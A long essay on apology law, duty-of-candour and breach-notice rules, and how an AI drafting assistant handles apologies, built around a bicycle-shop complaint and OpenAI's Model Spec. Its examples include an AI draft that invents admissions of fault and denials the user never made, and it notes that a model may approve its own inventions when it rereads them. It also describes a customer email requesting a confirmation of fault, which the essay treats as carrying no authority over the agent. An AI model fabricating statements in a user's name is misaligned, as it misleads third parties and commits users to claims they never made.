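If apologies help to settle disputes, laws that make apologising safer should reduce lawsuits. American legislators passed apology statutes partly for this reason. By 2026, 39 states, the District of Columbia and Guam had rules on medical apologies or sympathetic gestures, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in KevinMD's *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (2026).

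The title of *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) reflects its findings. The paper uses a large national insurer's malpractice claims from 2004 to 2011. The data covered about 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty, which the paper does not name for confidentiality reasons. Earlier researchers had used a public database that left out claims on which the insurer paid nothing.

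Among doctors who regularly performed surgery, the apology laws had no substantial effect on the chance of facing a claim or on the average payment. Among other doctors, the laws increased both, raising the probability of being sued to almost one and a half times the national average. McMichael and colleagues suggest that surgical patients are more likely to know about the risks already, whereas an apology may be the first sign to another patient that something went wrong. That patient can then find a lawyer, who can look for other evidence even if the jury never hears the apology.

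*Insuring Apologies* (McMichael, 2021), a later study of malpractice insurance, found that apology laws raised doctors' premiums by 10% to 16%. The increase was about $1,700 a year for internists, $5,000 for general surgeons and $7,200 for obstetricians. The figure for surgeons is surprising because the earlier study had found no substantial effect on claims against doctors who operate. But the earlier data came from a single specialty, and insurers may not base their prices on claims alone.

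The older evidence was less clear. *Why do apology laws fail* (2021), an economics paper, cites Ho and Liu's 2011 work among the studies showing that the laws reduce settlements and increase trials. But McMichael and colleagues call the results of Ho and Liu's two studies mixed, with some evidence that the laws work as intended.

### Why the laws and the apologies can have different effects

Robbennolt's and McMichael's findings can both be right because the studies measured different things. Robbennolt compared people who had received an apology with people who had not, while McMichael and his colleagues measured what happened to claims under the laws, whether or not any particular doctor had apologised. If the laws changed which doctors apologised, or what they said, the laws' effect on claims could be quite different from the effect of one good apology.

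The injured people also differed in how much they knew about what had happened to them. Robbennolt's pedestrians knew who had hit them and roughly how, so an apology could change their opinion of the cyclist but gave them little new information about the accident. A patient who feels worse after taking a new drug may blame her illness until the doctor apologises for getting the dose wrong. In *Apologies, Remorse, and Amends*, a review of research on apologies, Robbennolt (2024) recognises that apologies can motivate legal action as well as prevent it.

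Like the pedestrian, the bicycle customer already knows she was injured, so she learns nothing from "We are sorry you were hurt." But like the patient, she does not know about the mistake. If the shop tells her that someone left a cable loose, she may decide that £1,400 is too little. That risk is a strong reason not to guess about fault, but it hardly justifies hiding a fault the shop has found, since the same mechanic may be servicing other people's brakes.

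The laws may also encourage the wrong kind of apology. Many of them protect only expressions of sympathy. Advisory Board's *Do 'apology laws' work?* (2019) describes them as preventing a doctor's admission of error from being used against the doctor, but that is true only in some states. A law that protects only sympathy makes it safer to give the kind of apology that left 40% of Robbennolt's participants unsure, without protecting apologies that admit fault, which worked best.

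Legal protection might in theory make apologies less convincing. When an apology could lose the sender a lawsuit, people may take it as a sign that he means it. If the law removes that risk, an insincere person can apologise just as safely, and recipients may trust all apologies less. *Why do apology laws fail* uses a signalling model of this general type, in which defendants choose whether to apologise and plaintiffs choose whether to accept. In the model, making apologies inadmissible leads to more settlements, as legislators hoped, but also has an unintended effect.

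Robbennolt's experiments give this theory little support. She told some participants, through a neighbour who was a lawyer, that the cyclist's apology could not be used in court, and told others that it could. Participants noticed the difference, and were less likely to see the apology as an attempt to avoid a lawsuit if it could be used in court. But they did not find it more sincere or become more willing to settle. Robbennolt warned that people might be more suspicious of a legally protected apology if it came from a company or with a less generous offer.

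McMichael and his colleagues advise individual doctors not to apologise except as part of a formal programme for disclosing errors. This is the best argument for an assistant that removes apologies, and a doctor in one of the states they studied should take it seriously. But the advice goes further than their results, because they studied apology laws and did not compare doctors who apologised with doctors who did not. They also acknowledge that case studies of disclosure programmes have found fewer lawsuits and lower payments. Those programmes are typically at university hospitals and involve more than apologising, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from the apology.

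### "I am sorry you felt"

Organisations that are afraid of apologising usually still say "sorry", but they attach it to something harmless. McCreaddie, Benwell and Gritti (2021), in *A qualitative study of National Health Service (NHS) complaint-responses*, examined 59 replies from one Scottish health area to complaints collected over a month. In 31 of them, the writer did not say whether the service had upheld the complaint. Where the writer stated the outcome or the researchers could infer it, the service had upheld 12 of 16 complaints about a single issue, such as an appointment or parking, but only 11 of 35 about more complex problems with care.

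The researchers call "I am sorry you feel" a "fauxpology" because it treats the complainant's feelings as the problem rather than what the staff did. One man wrote that his wife had felt "humiliated and demeaned" during a consultation. The person who replied wrote that "you felt the consultation did not go as planned" and assured him that the doctor had carried it out with care and attention. In other replies, the writers excused staff by saying that they had meant well or that the hospital had been busy.

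One letter concerns a cancer patient whose doctor had prescribed a drug twice a day instead of once, a mistake the patient's daughter spotted on the medication chart. The hospital first said that it was sorry for what the daughter "felt" and that her mother's clinical management was appropriate. It then said that the service had fallen short and offered "sincere and unreserved apologies", but added that the error could not have caused harm because the maximum dose was higher than the dose prescribed.

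This letter sounded as if the hospital was conceding nothing, but it gave the hospital little of the legal protection that might justify that tone. The hospital conceded the most useful fact when it plainly admitted that the doctor had prescribed the wrong dose, which is the same kind of factual admission as "we left the brake cable loose".

In 13 cases, the writers rejected all or most of the complaint but implied an admission by describing changes to practice or training that had followed from it. A complainant or a solicitor might reasonably ask why the hospital was changing something it had done properly.

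McCreaddie and colleagues did not ask the complainants how they reacted to these letters, so their study cannot show that defensive wording led to appeals or lawsuits. They do note that the ombudsman upholds more than half of the complaints that local services fail to resolve. That suggests many people had good reason to persist, but it is weak evidence about the effect of any one phrase.

Their criticism makes it harder to use a phrase like "You tell us that your brakes failed two days after the service". Attributing the claim to the customer avoids an admission of fault, but an assistant that attributes everything to her will produce "We are sorry that you feel you were injured". The shop cannot yet know whether its service caused the accident, so it can fairly present that as her account, but it has no good reason to treat her broken wrist as a matter of opinion.

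### The duty of candour

Health and care providers in England have a duty of candour, a legal duty to tell patients about certain harm and to apologise. It is set out in Regulation 20 of the Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014 and applies to NHS bodies and other providers that must register with the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. They must be open with patients generally and follow a specific procedure after a "notifiable safety incident".

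For an NHS body, this is an unintended or unexpected incident during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, could cause or appears to have caused one of the following:

- a death that results directly from the incident and not from the natural course of the illness;
- severe or moderate harm;
- psychological harm lasting at least 28 days.

Other providers have a separate list, which includes prolonged pain, a shortened life expectancy, and injuries that need treatment to prevent death or lasting damage. None of these definitions depends on fault. A known complication can trigger the duty even if the surgeon did everything correctly, while a serious mistake that could not have hurt anyone may not. If the cancer patient had been treated in England, and her hospital was right that the extra dose was harmless, the specific procedure might not have applied to her.

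A provider that knows of a notifiable incident must tell the patient, or someone acting for her, as soon as reasonably practicable. The provider's representative must do this in person, give a true account of everything the provider knows so far, explain what further enquiries it thinks are appropriate, and apologise. The provider must also offer reasonable support and keep a written record. It must then send a written notice with the same facts, details of the enquiries and their results, and another apology. Failing to give the initial notification properly can be a criminal offence.

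The regulation defines an apology as "an expression of sorrow or regret" about the incident. An apology that only expresses sympathy therefore meets this definition, and the provider does not have to say that it was negligent. But the notice must also include the facts, so a private clinic that left them out would be in breach even if it wrote "We are so sorry for what you have been through".

Suppose a clinic in Leeds gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a painkiller, and she spends two nights in intensive care. The manager asks an assistant for a short, sympathetic follow-up letter that does not admit liability. A cautious assistant might write that she "experienced an unexpected reaction to medication". This is untrue, because the clinic knows it gave her too much. The law requires the clinic to tell her that a nurse gave her 50 milligrams instead of 5, although that sort of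 statement would be risky in a bicycle shop's email.

An assistant could also breach the duty by adding too much. The account has to be true to the best of the provider's knowledge, and if nobody yet knows why the nurse gave the wrong dose, "because she misread the label" is a guess. The clinic can say that it does not know the cause and explain how it plans to find out, and it does not have to admit negligence.

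The patient's solicitor may still use the facts in the letter, and a tenfold overdose needs little explanation, so candour can cost the clinic a good deal of money. Parliament's regulation leaves the clinic to bear this cost because otherwise the patient might never learn what happened to her.

### What a data-breach notice must contain

The bicycle shop has no duty of candour, but it holds its customers' personal details. If an employee emails the customer list to the wrong person, the shop may have to report the breach under Articles 33 and 34 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

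Article 33 covers the report to the data-protection regulator. The shop must make it without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The report has to contain:

- the nature of the breach, including, where possible, the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records involved;
- a contact who can give more information;
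- the likely consequences;
- what the shop has done or proposes to do about it, including any steps to limit the harm.

Under Article 34, the shop must also tell the people affected, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. The message must describe the breach in clear and plain language and include the contact, the likely consequences and the remedial steps. The shop does not have to send it if, for example, strong encryption made the data unreadable to anyone who received it. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the shop can instead make a public announcement that informs them just as effectively.

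Neither article requires an apology or an acceptance of blame. The shop could meet its duty to describe the breach by writing, "On 2 October, one of our staff sent a file to the wrong email address. It contained the names, home addresses and phone numbers of about 340 customers." Adding "We failed to protect your data and broke the law" would go well beyond that duty. A breach can happen despite reasonable precautions, and whether the shop's were adequate is a separate legal question.

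The distinction only partly helps the shop, since a customer who claims compensation can quote the sentence about the wrong address. But leaving that fact out would defeat the purpose of the notice, because a customer who reads only that the shop "recently became aware of an incident" cannot tell whether to expect scam calls or to change her password.

An assistant asked to make the notice reassuring might add "We have no evidence that anyone has misused your information". Customers will probably take this to mean that somebody checked for misuse. If nobody has, the shop has falsely reassured them, and they may not protect themselves. Article 33 lets the shop send the regulator information in stages if it does not have everything at once, so it does not need to guess to meet the deadline.

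Such a notice can easily include an apology that only expresses sympathy, and most customers would find the notice odd without one. The shop can write "We are sorry that this happened and for the worry it may cause" without omitting any required facts or commenting on whether it broke the law.

### Whether an AI-written apology still counts

Even a well-judged apology may lose some of its value if the recipient thinks a machine wrote it. A New Zealand judge considered this in 2026 when he sentenced a woman who had pleaded guilty to arson and other charges. She had burned down a house and, while in custody, bitten a police officer. According to Landymore, in *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*, she sent one letter of apology to the judge and one to the victims.

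Judge Tom Gilbert, of the district court in Christchurch, asked two AI tools for a letter "expressing remorse for my offending". From the results, he thought it obvious that AI had generated a defendant's letters, "albeit with tweaks around the edges". He did not object to people using AI, but said a computer-generated letter did not help him much in deciding whether her remorse was genuine. Her lawyer wanted a 10% reduction in her sentence for remorse. Gilbert allowed 5%, which he thought "might be viewed as reasonably generous", and sentenced her to 27 months in prison.

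Her use of AI may not be the only reason she didn't get the other 5%. The judge might have doubted her remorse anyway, since she had apparently enjoyed telling the officer, whom she had bitten, that she had AIDS. He also gave her some credit despite the letters.

A Canadian judge was more forgiving about the writing. Castanet's *Judge suspects Kelowna prolific offender used AI to write court apology* reports that Justice Briana Hardwick had "a strong suspicion" that AI had helped John Michael Aronson with his statement to the court, because of its grammar, punctuation and vocabulary. She still accepted the sentiment as his own. She said the greater difficulty was that he had promised to reform before and hadn't. Robert Diab, a law professor, told Castanet that courts should not be too quick to dismiss such apologies, because some people who don't write well use AI to express themselves.

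Diab's point applies to many people who use drafting assistants. A shop owner who writes English as a second language may be sincerely sorry and still need help to say so. Good grammar is also weak evidence that a machine wrote something, and a judge or customer who relies on it will sometimes suspect people who write well without help.

A judge at sentencing is directly assessing remorse, while the bicycle customer complaining about her brakes mainly wants compensation, and perhaps an explanation. But her opinion of the owner could matter too. In Robbennolt's first experiment, the apology that accepted fault seemed to work partly by convincing people that the cyclist felt regret and would be more careful. If the customer believes that the owner simply sent whatever the AI assistant produced, she has less reason to think the owner feels regret or will be more careful.

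The experiments on AI-written replies do not show how much this matters. In the experiment on hospital complaints, the people who preferred GPT-4's replies did not know that a machine had written them. Participants in the study by Ashktorab and colleagues knew they were judging a chatbot, but it was apologising for its own errors, so they did not have to decide whether a person behind the words meant them. To answer the question for the shop, researchers would need to give people the same apology from a business and tell only some of them that AI had drafted it.

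Ashktorab and colleagues draw on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of the most serious kind of apology. Some appear in the text, such as setting out the facts, accepting responsibility and recognising the harm. Others depend on the person apologising, who must be responsible for the wrong, intend to change and feel sorry. An assistant can write an apology that appears to have all twelve, but only the owner can supply the second group.

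At the opposite extreme, they describe the rote apology, such as a recorded message apologising for keeping callers on hold. It does little harm after a minor delay but can be insulting after a serious injury. An AI-written apology can fall into the same category even if its wording is unique, because the customer may recognise the style. A detail that only the shop could know, such as "I have set aside Thursday morning to inspect your bicycle with you", would help show that a person had thought about her case, provided he really has set aside the morning.

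The owner could also damage a sincere apology by lying about how he wrote it. Landymore mentions a lawyer who was caught submitting court filings that contained AI fabrications. He submitted an explanation that AI had also written, denied using AI to write it, later apologised for it, and then retracted his admission. By then, another apology from him was unlikely to persuade anyone, even if he wrote it himself.

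## What an assistant should write, ask and flag

The bicycle shop owner still has an email to answer, and because his request is brief, the assistant must decide most of what the reply says. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules on guessing what a user wants, rewriting text, being honest with third parties and sending emails. Those rules do not mention apologies, but an assistant that followed them would not have written the sentence about the loose brake cable.

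### Rules that already apply

OpenAI has revised the October 2025 edition twice, so some of its wording may have changed. According to the *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", which might include a customer's unproved claim that a repair caused her accident. OpenAI does not promise that its models follow the rules, and its post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document partly a target. In OpenAI's own tests, later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. The tests covered much more than emails, so the score does not measure how often the models add an apology.

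A model that is unsure of a detail should leave it out if the answer does not need it. OpenAI is strict about even small assumptions. In one example, a user asks what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, and OpenAI marks an answer as a violation because it calls the nurse "her". Guessing which part of a bicycle failed is a much bigger assumption.

A model asked to translate or otherwise transform a text should change only what the user asked it to change. OpenAI gives the example of a programmer who wants type labels added to a short function that probably contains a bug. In a chat, the model should add the labels, leave the bug alone and mention it underneath. An assistant could treat a denial the same way. If the owner has written "The brakes were working when you collected it" and wants a softer email, the assistant should keep that sentence and tell him separately if it sounds harsh.

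A request for warmth does invite some changes, and another of OpenAI's examples helps show which. A shop tells its assistant to follow a customer's preferences on style but not on substance. The customer wants a thank-you at the end of every message and any shipping discount he asks for. The model should thank him and refuse the discount. In the bicycle shop's email, "We are sorry you were hurt" is similar to the thank-you, while "We will cover your costs" is a matter of substance.

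OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead third parties by making untrue statements or deliberately withholding important information. Users can override this default only with an explicit instruction, and "Make it warm" does not explicitly instruct the assistant to tell the customer about a fault that nobody has found.

These rules are less useful when the concession is true, as it was in the letters for Rashid. OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely object to a request that goes against the user's interests but respects the user's final decision. To object in Rashid's case, though, the model would have to know that "the outstanding balance" could restart a time limit. Models should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and a reasonable person who knows no law might happily apologise for everything.

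OpenAI wants models to ask clarifying questions in a chat, but when software uses the answer directly, they should return exactly what the developer requested, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. If an email program has a "make it warmer" button and the developer requested only the rewritten email, the model has nowhere to put a question or a warning. The developer can solve this by adding a separate place for them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a coding tool has one function for answers and another for clarifying questions. An email program could similarly show notes in a panel beside the draft.

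### Checking a draft before the user sees it

The following procedure is a proposal based on these rules and the court cases, not a tested method. Before showing a draft to the user, the assistant should:

1. List every statement of fact, acceptance of fault, acceptance of liability and promise in the draft, including any inside a longer phrase. "We are sorry your brakes failed after our service" contains a statement about the brakes.
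2. Find where the user said each of these things. A job sheet or an inspection report that he supplied also counts, but the customer's email shows only what she claims.
3. Remove anything that has no source, attribute it to the person who claimed it, or leave a gap in square brackets for the user to fill.
4. Keep the sympathy.
5. If the user wants to accept fault, write that clearly and add one short note about his insurer, a time limit or legal advice, depending on the facts.
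6. Ask a question only if the answer would change the draft.

A model is probably most likely to go wrong when tracing statements to their source, because it may approve its own inventions when it rereads them. A developer could have the model quote the user's words that support each statement, then use ordinary software to confirm that those words appear in the conversation. This would catch the mention of the cable, which came from neither the owner nor the customer, but it would miss cases where the model quoted the owner correctly and still misunderstood him.

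The assistant can usually keep the message and change only its tone. Nguyen and colleagues think many of the emails people wrote for their workplace game had the right message in the wrong tone. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded 40% of the time with their own emails and almost every time when they rewrote a person's email. This suggests that a model can make a person's message more persuasive, at least to a simulated employee.

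Two of OpenAI's examples show when a model should ask a question before answering. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should first ask about him, because a generic card would be little use. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and say it assumed that one was meant. The owner's request is more like the Rochester question. The assistant can write a useful reply with what it has, and asking him "Was it your fault?" would not help because he does not know yet. But if he had written "say sorry and sort out the money", the assistant should ask whether he wants to pay the £1,400 or only discuss it, since a wrong guess could commit him to paying.

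The note should address the risk the user faces. Someone accepting fault for an injury needs to know that their insurance policy may forbid it, while a debtor about to write "I know I owe you this" needs to know how that could affect the time limit for suing. If a user is making an offer in a real dispute, the assistant could mention the "without prejudice" label. When a clinic must tell a patient what went wrong, the note should not encourage it to leave out the facts.

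### Three replies to the customer

Suppose the assistant's first draft for the bicycle shop is this one:

> Dear [name],
>
> We are so sorry that your brakes failed after our service and that you broke your wrist. This should never have happened. We left the brake cable loose, and we have spoken to the mechanic about his work. We take full responsibility and will cover your costs.
>
> We are looking into it and will make sure this never happens to another customer.

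The assistant would then check each part against what the owner told it:

| Words in the draft | What they do | Source | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "your brakes failed after our service" | State a fact | The customer's claim | Attribute to her |
| "you broke your wrist" | State a fact | The customer's claim, which the shop has no reason to doubt | Keep as sympathy |
| "This should never have happened" | Suggest fault | None | Remove |
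| "We left the brake cable loose" | State a fact and accept fault | None | Remove |
| "we have spoken to the mechanic about his work" | State a fact and suggest fault | None | Remove |
| "We take full responsibility" | Accept liability | None | Remove |
| "will cover your costs" | Promise money without a limit | None | Remove |
| "We are looking into it" | State a fact | The owner's instruction | Keep |
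| "will make sure this never happens to another customer" | Promise something the shop cannot guarantee | None | Remove |

Only "We are looking into it" came from the owner. It also fits badly with the rest of the draft, in which the shop has already found the fault and spoken to the mechanic.

An assistant that merely avoided admissions might write this instead:

> Thank you for your email. We do not accept that our work caused your accident. Every bicycle leaves our workshop in a safe condition. We will not make any payment.

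This draft is nearly as bad. The assistant invented the owner's denial that he caused the accident, his claim that his workshop never makes mistakes and his refusal to pay, just as it invented the loose cable. If he finds a fault next week, he will have to withdraw the denial, and the customer will have good reason to doubt whatever he writes next. The procedure would remove everything except the thank-you.

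A warm holding reply, which leaves the question of fault open until the shop knows more, could read:

> Dear [name],
>
> I am very sorry that you broke your wrist, and I hope you are not in too much pain.
>
> You tell me that your brakes failed two days after we serviced your bicycle. We are looking into it. Please do not ride the bicycle or let anyone adjust the brakes in the meantime.
>
> I have your request for £1,400 and will write to you again by [date].

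The assistant would add this note for the owner:

> I have not said what caused the accident, because you are still looking into it. I added a request that she leave the bicycle as it is. Could you choose a date you can keep, and send her email to your liability insurer if you have one?

In its note, the assistant flags the sentence about leaving the bicycle alone because the owner did not ask for it. The sentence contains no admission, and it may prevent a second accident and preserve the best evidence of what happened. The assistant leaves out an offer to inspect the bicycle because the owner did not mention one, and his insurer may want to send its own engineer. It also leaves the date blank because a date such as "by Friday" is a promise, and only the owner knows whether he can keep it.

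The note mentions the insurer even though the reply accepts no fault, because the owner may still have to report the claim. If he never reads the note, he might send an email with "[date]" still in it, which would be embarrassing but would not concede anything.

### When the owner wants to own up

Now suppose that the owner has inspected the bicycle and writes: "The rear brake cable was loose. Dan says he forgot to tighten it when he did the service. That's our fault, so tell her, and say sorry properly." The assistant should do as he asks:

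> Dear [name],
>
> I inspected your bicycle and found that the rear brake cable was loose. Our mechanic forgot to tighten it during the service. That was our fault, and I am sorry.
>
> I am also very sorry about your wrist. Please do not ride the bicycle until someone has repaired the brakes.
>
> I have your request for £1,400 and will write to you about it by [date].

The note would be:

> This accepts fault, as you asked. Your insurance may require the insurer's consent first, so I suggest ringing them before you send it. I have not offered any money. Could you also check any other brakes Dan has worked on recently?

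The owner has now asked for the admission about the cable, and it is based on his inspection and the mechanic's own account. The assistant should not weaken it to "we may have fallen short of our usual standards", because the customer would then learn less than the owner wants her to know.

The assistant still admitted no more in the draft than he did. He did not say that the loose cable caused the accident, although the customer will probably conclude that it did. The assistant also left out the mechanic's name because the customer does not need it.

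OpenAI apparently wants its model to intervene earlier in some cases like this. In one example, a man who has said he is saving for a house asks for a resignation letter because he is quitting his job tomorrow. The model should pause before drafting to remind him about the house, and OpenAI marks simply writing the letter as a violation. That seems too protective for the bicycle shop. An owner who has decided to tell the truth should get the letter and the note together, so that he can ring his insurer and then send the letter without having to argue for it.

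If the insurer refuses to let him admit fault, he could send something shorter that is still true, such as "I am very sorry about your wrist. Our insurer is dealing with your claim. Please do not ride the bicycle until someone has repaired the brakes." He might decide to send the full apology anyway and risk his cover, and the assistant should respect that decision. In either case, he should send the warning about the brakes without waiting for the insurer's answer.

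### When software sends the reply

An owner who lets an AI agent answer the shop's emails unattended does not see these notes until after the emails are sent. OpenAI lists sending an email among the side effects that a model should control, and wants the user and the model to agree in advance on what the model may do and when it must stop for approval. In OpenAI's example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the model should offer to archive them instead so that he can recover them. An agent cannot take back an admission of fault once the customer has read it, so it has more reason to check before sending one.

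The agent should hold a message for the owner's approval if the message:

- accepts fault or liability, or denies it;
- gives a cause for an accident or reports the result of an inspection;
- offers money or free work beyond a limit the owner has set;
- acknowledges an old debt;
- answers someone who reports an injury, threatens to sue or asks for compensation.

The last of these rules would apply to the bicycle customer's email before the agent drafted a reply. In the meantime, the agent could send a short acknowledgment that the owner approved in advance, as long as the owner then reads the email himself. For example, the acknowledgment could read, "I am sorry to hear that you were hurt. I will read your email myself and reply within two working days."

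An admission should need approval even when the agent has found a source for it. If the agent reads "rear cable not tightened" on a job sheet, it hasn't invented the statement about the cable, but the owner may not have seen the sheet, and he needs to know about it before his customer does.

The agent must also distinguish the owner's instructions from the customer's. OpenAI tells models to treat text from outside sources, such as the emails an agent opens, as information with no authority unless the user has delegated some. If the customer's email ends, "Please confirm by return that your mechanic was at fault," the agent can tell the owner that she wants a confirmation, but her request alone does not authorize the agent to write one.

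When the agent asks for approval, it should show the owner the sentence that admits fault. OpenAI wants a model to explain what it will send and to whom when it asks for confirmation of a sensitive action. "This reply says that your mechanic left the cable loose. Send it?" gives the owner a fair chance of noticing the problem, while "Approve reply to customer?" is too vague.

If an admission has gone out by mistake, the agent should tell the owner immediately and ask what to do. It should not send its own correction, because that would be another statement nobody had checked.

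### Warnings that nobody reads

People ignore warnings they see too often. OpenAI cautions in its rules for agents that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. Users also seem to find caveats annoying. When OpenAI updated one of ChatGPT's models in March 2026 to give fewer unnecessary caveats, it said the changes reflected user feedback.

The assistant should put most of its effort into the draft, because an owner does not need a warning about a loose cable if the draft never mentions one. It should save its notes for decisions that only the user can make, and most emails will need none. For example, when a shop replies to a complaint about a late delivery, the assistant can write "Sorry, we forgot to post it" without adding a note about insurance.

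Where the assistant puts the note may also help. ChatGPT now supports "writing blocks" within its answers, so the assistant could put the draft in a block and the note just above it. The owner would then be less likely to miss the note or paste it into the email. Some owners will still skip it. That carries very little risk with the holding reply, but an owner who skips the note and sends the full admission could lose his insurance cover, so an email program might reasonably ask him to confirm before sending the admission.

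### The assistant as a defence lawyer

Some people will think an assistant shouldn't search an apology for legal risks. A customer with a broken wrist wants to hear from a person, and a draft that concedes nothing can sound as if a lawyer wrote it. McCreaddie and colleagues studied hospital replies that show how unpleasant this can be.

The procedure removes unsupported denials as readily as unsupported admissions, and it keeps the sympathy, so it does not favour the defence as a lawyer would. A defence lawyer might advise the owner to stay silent about a cable he knows was loose, but the assistant writes the admission when he asks for it.

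The objection applies more strongly to the note. An owner who was ready to apologise may read about his insurer and become too nervous to admit fault. The customer then gets a worse apology, and Robbennolt's first experiment suggests that he may find it harder to settle with her. Wording the note as "Please ring your insurer before you send this" can reduce this effect because it gives him something to do. "Admitting fault could invalidate your insurance" mainly gives him a reason to delete the apology. The assistant should also offer a version without the admission only if he asks for one.

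### Helping a firm to hide the truth

The holding reply is honest only while the owner does not know what happened. If he has found the loose cable and types, "Tell her we checked the bike and the brakes were fine," the assistant should refuse to write that. It should also refuse to tell her "We are looking into it" once he has finished looking, because that would now mislead her.

OpenAI's published rules do not clearly require this refusal. The rule against misleading third parties is a default, so the owner's explicit instruction can override it. But OpenAI warns that using a model's answers to mislead others may break its usage policies. Another rule, which users cannot override, requires models to operate within applicable law, but it is unclear how that applies to a dishonest letter.

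The assistant has stronger reasons to refuse to write the denial than the wording of those rules. The customer might believe the owner and ride the bicycle again. She might also give up a claim for money he owes her, and in England someone who dishonestly makes a false statement to avoid paying may commit fraud. She expects a true answer about her brakes, and the owner wants the denial only because she is likely to believe it. This differs from a satirical article, for which OpenAI allows a model to make up government statistics because readers do not expect them to be true.

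The denial could also hurt the owner. If the customer obtained his conversation with the assistant, her solicitor would have reason to challenge everything else he says, in a dispute he might have settled for £1,400.

If the assistant refuses to lie for the owner, it still should not email the customer the truth behind his back. OpenAI tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. The assistant can offer to write the full apology, or a shorter reply that passes her claim to the insurer and warns her not to ride. The shorter reply leaves out the cause, which a business may often do while an insurer handles a claim, although a care provider under the duty of candour could not. Some firms will use this option to avoid blame for as long as they can, and an assistant cannot make them admit fault, although it can keep lies out of its drafts.

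The assistant should not demand proof of a denial either. If the owner says he tested the brakes before returning the bicycle, it should plainly write "I tested the brakes before you collected it" and not apologize for the denial. He may be mistaken, but the assistant has no better information, and an honest denial tells the customer the owner's position.

### Legal information and legal advice

A note about insurance could look like the start of legal advice, which an assistant is poorly placed to give. OpenAI wants models to give users legal information with a brief disclaimer and leave definitive advice to professionals, but it does not want them to use the disclaimer to avoid answering. In one example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and the model explains that it is not a licensed adviser and offers only generalities about goals and risk. OpenAI marks this response as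 a violation.

An assistant can tell the owner, "Your insurance may require the insurer's consent first, so please ring them", because this identifies a possible problem and refers the owner to someone who can read the policy. It should not say, "The law protects this apology, so you can safely send it", which would badly mislead an English owner.

Because of the wrist injury, the owner may also need a solicitor, particularly if he has no insurance. The assistant can tell him so in one sentence. It should not estimate his chances of winning, and he does not need a summary of apology law in six jurisdictions to answer the email.
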